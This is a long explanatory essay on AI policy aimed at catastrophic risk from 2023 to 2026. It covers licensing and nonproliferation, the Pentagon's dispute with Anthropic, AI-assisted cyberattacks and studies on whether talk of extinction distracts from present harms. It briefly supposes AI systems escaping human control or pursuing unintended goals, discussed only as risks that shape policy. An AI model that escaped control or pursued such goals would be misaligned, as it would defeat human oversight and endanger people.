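# Harms Attributed to AI Policy Aimed at Catastrophic Risk, and What the Record of 2023 to 2026 Shows

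## Catastrophe-driven AI policy and how to test a claim that it does harm

Catastrophe-driven AI policy is any AI rule, programme or proposal whose main stated purpose is to prevent human extinction or a mass-casualty disaster. Governments, companies and foundations have produced a good deal of it since 2023. Critics blame it for surveillance, an arms race with China, harmful delay, secrecy, protection of the leading companies, and harm to open models and academic research. They also say it draws effort away from present harms, meaning the damage AI already does through discrimination, fraud, job loss or injury to chatbot users. Such a claim can be true, a forecast that nobody has checked yet, or right about the damage but wrong about its cause.

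There is no agreed threshold for how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely, and proposes keeping "existential" for the extinction of humanity. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, current US state bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. All of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The European Union also counts violations of rights, large-scale manipulation and environmental harm, so only part of its AI Act is catastrophe-driven in the sense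 above.

### The instruments

Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often identify them by compute, the processing power that goes into training or running a model, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A compute threshold, often 10^26 operations of training, is the amount above which a rule applies. The main instruments are these:

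- Disclosure laws make developers publish a safety framework, a document saying how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and often make them report serious incidents.
- Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before training or releasing a model.
- Compute monitoring uses reporting, customer checks, chip tracking or inspection to reveal who trains or runs large models.
- Export controls stop certain countries or people from obtaining advanced chips or models.
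- Limits on open weights restrict the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
- Pauses halt or slow the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds.
- Safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers.

Licences, export controls and bans on open weights are forms of nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The usual alternative is resilience, which strengthens society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. Examples include better screening of synthetic-biology orders and helping hospitals find security flaws in their software.

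The policy instruments vary widely in severity. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, the more it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and the more it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and they call export controls on chips modest. They are alarmed by licences and restrictions on open weights, which they think governments would need to enforce nonproliferation seriously. They support transparency requirements and auditing, so it is possible to oppose licensing without opposing disclosure laws.

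### From the extinction statement to the 2026 accord

On 30 May 2023, two months after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It urged the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also calls for action on the harms people already experience from AI, which is often overlooked in the later dispute over whether extinction risk distracts from those harms.

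AI policy moved quickly in 2023. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing, European negotiators reworked the AI Act to cover generative models, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October, and Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed safety commitments in Seoul. The hardest fight was over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

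The United States then turned towards deregulation. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind any earlier actions that stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several states went the other way, and California and New York enacted disclosure laws before the end of the year. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

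AI safety became a White House concern again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials briefly considered requiring government review before release. In June, the government instead issued a voluntary framework, along with an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a sister model, Fable.

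On 8 September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a thread of posts that drew 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which is sympathetic to the safety side, reports that lawmakers then called for regulation and several laboratory heads supported "pacing" development, and that within days there was a counter-campaign in which Trump called fears of AI taking over "a HOAX". On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

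### The skeptics and the defenders, and what each has at stake

People who agree that catastrophe-driven policy does harm often agree on little else. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with manifestos by the investor Marc Andreessen and by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised groups. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development. Neither Andreessen nor DAIR shares that fear, but Andreessen regards regulators as an obstacle to growth that will benefit everyone, while DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems altogether.

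Narayanan and Kapoor speak for a more moderate group, the "normal technology" scholars. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will spread over decades. They argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. They object on practical grounds, because knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, and on grounds of legitimacy, because they think the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say the concern about legitimacy motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's 2024 bill, and grant that other opponents were companies acting in their own interest. Their own stake is mostly reputational, though Kapoor is also a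 fellow at Mozilla, which promotes open-source software.

Researchers and writers who focus on AI's present harms object that catastrophic risk draws attention away from them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three consequences of talk about extinction: misallocated resources, regulatory capture (the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain), and public acceptance of present harm as necessary to avert an apocalypse. El Louadi's description of AI as narrow and far from dangerous has become harder to defend since November 2025, but the claim about attention does not depend on it. After Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) made much the same complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centres and military AI as the neglected subjects. These critics compete with safety researchers for grants and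 officials' time. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) includes money and rivalry among the causes of the split between the two research communities, but warns against treating them as the whole explanation.

Open-source developers have a narrower complaint. A rule that assumes a developer keeps control of a model after release is hard to apply once other people have copied the weights. SB 1047's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, was among its most disputed provisions, and the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left it out. The potential losses for open-source developers range from a graduate student's access to tools to the business strategy of a company such as Meta, which in 2023 was the best-known American publisher of open weights.

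Accelerationist investors and officials want AI built faster and think most rules obstruct it. Vance told the Paris audience that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). El Louadi makes nearly the same accusation, but Vance concluded that fewer rules are needed, while El Louadi wants more, directed at surveillance, job loss and concentrated power. The investors have a clear commercial interest. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (US campaign committees that can raise and spend without limit). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

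The defenders also have interests. Anthropic, which sells frontier models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the related super PACs (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The budgets of safety nonprofits and government institutes depend on other people taking the danger seriously. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the AI safety field as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats preventing extinction as a long-term moral priority.

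In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's disclosure law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

Interests like these are a reason to check what each side says, but they don't fit neatly with the theory that incumbents want regulation. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, and by 2025 its president was paying to keep regulation light. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds that worry about AI catastrophe is common outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. That is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting policies do harm.

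### Four questions for any charge of harm

1. Did anyone adopt the policy?
2. Was the prevention of catastrophe its reason?
3. Did the harm occur?
4. Would it have occurred anyway?

It can be hard to tell whether a policy was adopted, because bills change before they become law. New York's RAISE Act originally required evaluation by outside experts, but that requirement was removed before the governor signed the bill. California's SB 53 was amended in July 2025 to include a similar requirement, which was dropped from the final text. Illinois kept one in its law. A complaint about the cost of compulsory audits may therefore be valid in Illinois but does not apply in California.

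The question of reasons is whether a harm came from catastrophe-driven policy or from another motive, such as rivalry with China or commercial interest. A measure's stated purpose is the first thing to check, but it may not be the only purpose. The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable is hard to classify. CSIS counts it among the signs of the administration's new concern about safety, but a government that only wanted to keep a technical lead could have issued the same order. It is fair to attribute harm from a measure like this partly to concern about catastrophe.

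Asking whether the harm occurred requires separating observations from predictions. Vance's warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" is a prediction, and testing it would require specifying which firms or what investment should have disappeared, and by when. Some losses are hard to count even after they occur. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people forgo when policy restricts AI, so a lack of recorded losses is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

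Testing whether the harm would have occurred anyway requires comparison with places that lack the rule, the years before it, or developers who fall below its threshold. Even a claim that holds up on all four questions establishes only that the policy did harm. The policy may still have been worth having if it prevented a disaster, but prevented disasters, like products that were never built, are hard to observe.

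### An invented case

In a hypothetical country, parliament cites the danger of engineered pandemics and requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. Over the next year, a university laboratory that used to release four open-weight models a year releases none, and its director blames the law.

Parliament adopted the law to prevent catastrophe, and the harm is real, since the laboratory's releases fell from four to zero. But the law never applied to the laboratory, whose largest model took 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The laboratory's grant for computing time also ran out that spring, and comparable laboratories in a neighbouring country with no such law cut their releases just as sharply. The claim that the law did harm therefore fails on the last question.

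The director may still have a case against the draft bill or against public talk about catastrophe. Suppose the draft had contained a clause making developers liable for modified copies of their models, and the university's lawyers had therefore held back a finished model for five months until parliament removed the clause. The proposal would then have caused the delay, not the law as passed. Suppose also that a foundation, after a run of newspaper articles about extinction, moved a grant from the laboratory's work on fraud detection to research on runaway AI. Public talk caused that loss, which would have happened even without any legislation.

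Laws, proposals and talk leave different kinds of evidence. A law puts duties on identifiable people, who can say what they did to comply and what it cost. For a failed bill such as SB 1047, the relevant evidence is conduct that changed between its introduction and its defeat. Talk, such as the 2023 extinction statement, creates no duties, so the test of adoption is whether an official, funder or company acted on it. To show that talk did harm, a critic needs to identify a particular decision, such as moving a grant or shelving a bill, and give some evidence of what the person who made it would otherwise have done.

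## The argument that limiting who has powerful AI makes society less safe

Supporters of nonproliferation want to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the attempt would leave society more exposed to those people. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute rests the case on four premises:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A rich company or a state can afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else.
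2. Enforcement has to get harsher as costs fall. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and watching large data centres achieves little once people can train a dangerous model outside them.
3. Fewer suppliers means shared weaknesses. When many products run on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of the model's weights or a failure of its safety training would also do more damage, and only a few companies' staff would have the deep access that safety research requires.
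4. Attention moves away from downstream defences, meaning protections at the point where an attack lands, such as email filters, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

They prefer downstream defences because, in their view, misuse is hard to control inside the model. A fraudster planning a phishing campaign might ask a model for a persuasive email, as a marketer might. The email becomes harmful when the fraudster combines it with stolen passwords and scraped profiles, and the model has no information about that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safeguards in the model will either block legitimate work or fail to stop determined attackers. Strict limits would also take tools away from defenders. Google, for instance, has added language models to its software for finding security flaws in open-source programs.

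Critics of nonproliferation argue both that it cannot work and that it would leave the market to a handful of suppliers. Both claims can be true if the rules restrict only people who obey the law. A hospital would then choose between two or three approved models, while a criminal gang used a copied one. This remains a prediction, because the United States has adopted neither a general licensing system nor a ban on open weights.

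Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their conclusion depends on what AI turns out to be. If a future system could escape human control, keeping it in few hands might be necessary, and releasing open models might be disastrous. Most of the resilience measures they recommend, including incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not such a system is built. Promoting open models is an exception, but they would still do it, cautiously, and change course if the evidence changed.

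One can also argue for resilience without arguing against nonproliferation. Jackson's paper for the research organisation RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems. Jackson expects frequent accidents, well short of catastrophe, that would reduce the benefits of AI, and argues that a country good at absorbing them could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

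### What counts as an extraordinary intervention

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge whether a measure is extraordinary, namely whether it is precautionary, burdens bystanders, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure can count as extraordinary without meeting all three. They say that the more criteria it meets, the stronger its justification must be, and that precaution is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists.

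Testing models before release under a voluntary agreement scores low because a company can decline and the public loses little, even though the testing is precautionary and the version the US government issued in June 2026 came from the executive rather than Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan say such testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February 2026 scores much higher. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). This threatened to burden thousands of firms that had no part in the dispute. The statute behind one of the two designations lets an agency head act alone and, in an emergency, delay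 notifying the supplier. The Pentagon's action does not get the maximum score, because Congress passed that statute and it gives the supplier the right to respond and to go to court.

Chip export controls fit the criteria less well. They restrict buyers before any harm occurs, they apply to everyone in the target country, and officials can issue them without a new law. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless call them modest, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods and reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Whether a measure is routine is not one of their three criteria, so the criteria alone do not determine which measures they object to.

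### The Anthropic designation

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as an early sign of what nonproliferation would lead to. They fear that enforcement would spread from open-weight models to ordinary paid access, and that officials would eventually decide which AI research and products anyone can share. Whether the designation supports that fear depends on why the Pentagon made it.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then asked to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Lawfare reported that Hegseth set a deadline, Anthropic let it pass, and on 27 February he announced the supply chain risk designation,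 immediately after Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal bases, and the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation against a critic of the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin observed the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a danger, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted the Pentagon's explanation that it could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. Claude's built-in restrictions had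 already blocked some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Both courts described the government as punishing or avoiding a company that had placed limits on its own product, and neither found that the Pentagon was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe played at most an indirect part. Anthropic also blocks Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the D.C. Circuit listed those blocks among the company's restrictions, but the dispute was over other uses. The designation was an exercise of state power and may have done damage, but it is not an example of policy aimed at preventing catastrophe.

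The ruling could still set a precedent. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules. A later government could try to use the same power to enforce nonproliferation. But a supply chain risk designation controls what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, and gives officials no authority over what a laboratory may publish.

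Kapoor and Narayanan also mentioned rumours of compulsory licensing. The government chose its voluntary framework a few weeks later, which is evidence against steady escalation. The June directive on Mythos and Fable is evidence for it, though the motive for the directive is uncertain.

### Legitimacy and the use of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and this objection would apply even if nonproliferation worked. Funding defences against the same risk restricts nobody's freedom, so it needs less justification than a licence requirement. They don't think anyone can quantify the harm of violating this principle, so they object to treating it as one more harm to weigh against the benefits.

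The principle is more persuasive for religious or moral doctrines than for forecasts. Governments often restrict conduct based on predictions that some informed people reject, such as predictions about new drugs and financial products. Leaving AI unrestricted also depends on a contested belief, that the danger is small or manageable, which the people who would bear the danger could reasonably reject. A vote in an elected legislature is the usual way to act despite such disagreement, so the objection is stronger against an executive order than against a law like California's.

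They object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe because there is too little evidence to estimate them. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an outcome with value *U* and a 10% chance of occurring counts as 0.1 × *U*. An insurer can estimate that percentage from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the deck. For an AI catastrophe, there is neither a set of similar past events nor a reliable model, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude.

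Narayanan and Kapoor also separate two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurement could settle which. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war mostly reflects uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues goals its developers did not intend, in the same class as the asteroid, and they call it speculative because research may show that the true risk is zero.

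Critics reply that the risk looks more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on how billions of people and organisations use AI, which no single measurement could reveal. If so, the lack of a firm probability is no reason to wait, since governments have spent heavily on preventing nuclear war without knowing how likely it is.

Rough estimates can also be enough for some decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a rule would cut its probability by a tenth. The rule is worth $100 million if the probability is 0.1%, and $10 billion if it is 10%. A disclosure law that costs $20 million is worth having at either probability, but a licensing system that costs $1 billion is worth having only if the probability is above 1%.

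This calculation assumes that the rule reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation does, and think it might increase the risk. Estimating the size of the danger cannot settle that question. They propose choosing policies that do well whichever view is right. Incident reporting is one such policy, but by their own account open models help in one future and hurt in the other, so anyone deciding about open models has to judge which future is more likely.

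### Nuclear weapons, encryption and bomb instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, they argue, are well known, and rivals can match a leading model within months. Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too, but a weaker one. They limit who can train the largest models but do much less to stop someone from running a copy of a finished model. The comparison is a good argument that AI would be harder to control, but a poor one that controls do more harm than good, since few people think the world would be safer if no one had tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

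Encryption is a better precedent for the critics. In the 1990s the US government argued that strong encryption would help criminals hide from the police. It restricted exports, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. Encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce, and ordinary users gained more from it than officials had expected.

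But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A model that finds security flaws can protect its user or attack somebody else, and one that helped design a pathogen could, at worst, do far more harm than a criminal's unreadable messages. The encryption controls are also a precedent picked with hindsight. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a case that went the other way, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped lead to expanded FBI surveillance, which the public accepted.

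The bomb-instructions bill suggests a different conclusion from the one they draw: a first draft is a bad guide to the final law, so long as the measure goes through a legislature. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose overbroad first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. California's path from SB 1047 to the milder SB 53 was similar.

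### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the wisest pieces written about AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He raised the possibility that AI will start to improve itself and could then develop dangerous abilities faster than economies or laws can adjust. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI will start improving itself by 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May essay in reply. By their account, Thompson accepts their view that the economic effects will be slow, but thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

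They answer that slow economic change was never their reason for optimism about misuse. An attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They also complain that Thompson does not say where the restrictions would end. That is a fair criticism of a vague proposal, but a more careful one might be able to set a limit.

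Other critics think that if AI is abnormal, both restriction and resilience are needed, and that a temporary restriction may make resilience possible. Kapoor and Narayanan nearly agree. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they disagree with anyone who would rely on that gap lasting.

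The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, and in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Defenders were evidently using the time, but it is unclear how much the restriction contributed, since the warning alone might have prompted the same work.

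### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in attacks soon followed, and on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, which can direct an AI model through an entire intrusion. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

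The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This supports the premise that capabilities spread despite controls, and it matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI intrusion tools would reach more states and criminals by 2027. It also lends some support to restriction, because freely available models were helping to cause harm.

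Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about defence held up less well. They wrote in 2025 that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. Past experience supported them, since programs that find flaws at superhuman scale have been freely available for years and have mostly made software safer. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, judged in autumn 2026 that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough to use as freely as attackers could use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had already become more cautious by May that year, warning that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk.

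The evidence gives more support to their argument for resilience. The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that the current tools were noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. That is strong evidence that basic security works against cheap AI tools, but it also means that many victims did not have basic security in place.

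The finding may not hold for better models. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's advice, to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours, was still a form of resilience. A bank may manage that, but a small hospital with no security staff probably cannot.

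Governments and companies have often declined to pay for these defences. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government has been slow to act even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

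They trace the neglect of resilience to decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure in Washington, and note that governments were underinvesting in pandemic prevention long before anyone proposed to license AI models. That explanation weakens the fourth premise of their original argument, that nonproliferation draws attention away from downstream defences, because resilience would probably have been underfunded anyway. Their warning against relying on restriction alone is stronger, because a single breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train would leave a country with neither the restriction nor the defences.

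## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

People who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that it makes the public worry less about present harms, that it moves money and researchers away from them, or that it uses up effort legislators would otherwise spend on them. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, is mainly concerned about public debate. El Louadi quotes her as saying in November 2025 that public conversation "is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios" while three or four companies amass computing power. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, regards talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender,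 writing in Scientific American in 2023, also worried about research, complaining that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said the same year that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts both resources and legislators' attention. The editors of Nature thought doomsday talk weakened regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disagrees with them, quotes their call for "discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them".

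All these complaints assume a fixed supply of worry, grant money or legislative time. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If it moves $4 million to catastrophic risk, work on present harms loses that money. If it instead raises its AI budget to $16 million and spends the extra $6 million on catastrophic risk, work on present harms loses nothing, though its share of the budget falls from 100% to about 63%. A critic could still say the new money should have gone to present harms, but that is a disagreement about priorities.

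*Examining Popular Arguments* considers how extinction talk might distract from present harms and finds little evidence that it does. Critics say the talk attracts investment, but the paper attributes both to the success of ChatGPT. Critics also say it lets technology executives dominate policy debates, but executives in other industries have long done so, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. The paper concedes some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritise cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

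### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

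Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

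Participants then rated various outcomes, mainly on how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
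|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

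The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger and asked everyone to rate every statement rather than one per category as in the second, found no such drop. Respondents in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

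Neither author seems to have had a stake in this result. Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, a phrase a safety campaigner would be unlikely to use. Her conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the paper's title. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

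That caution is justified because five headlines are few compared with months of news coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, whereas editors have limited space. Because the control group read nothing, the experiment resembles adding extinction stories to a person's reading more than replacing stories about present harms with them. If editors dropped a report on biased hiring software to make room for one on rogue AI, this experiment would not detect the loss.

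The experiments also did not test officials or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as humanlike, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but says it does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

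Narayanan went further when the paper came out, writing that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind over a year earlier. He also no longer believed the version about political coalitions. He thought that since Biden's 2023 order, campaigners on safety and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

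Talk of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Unlike a rating scale, the survey made people choose between messages. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least.

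Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and did best among 18-to-24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about another catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction, had modest appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

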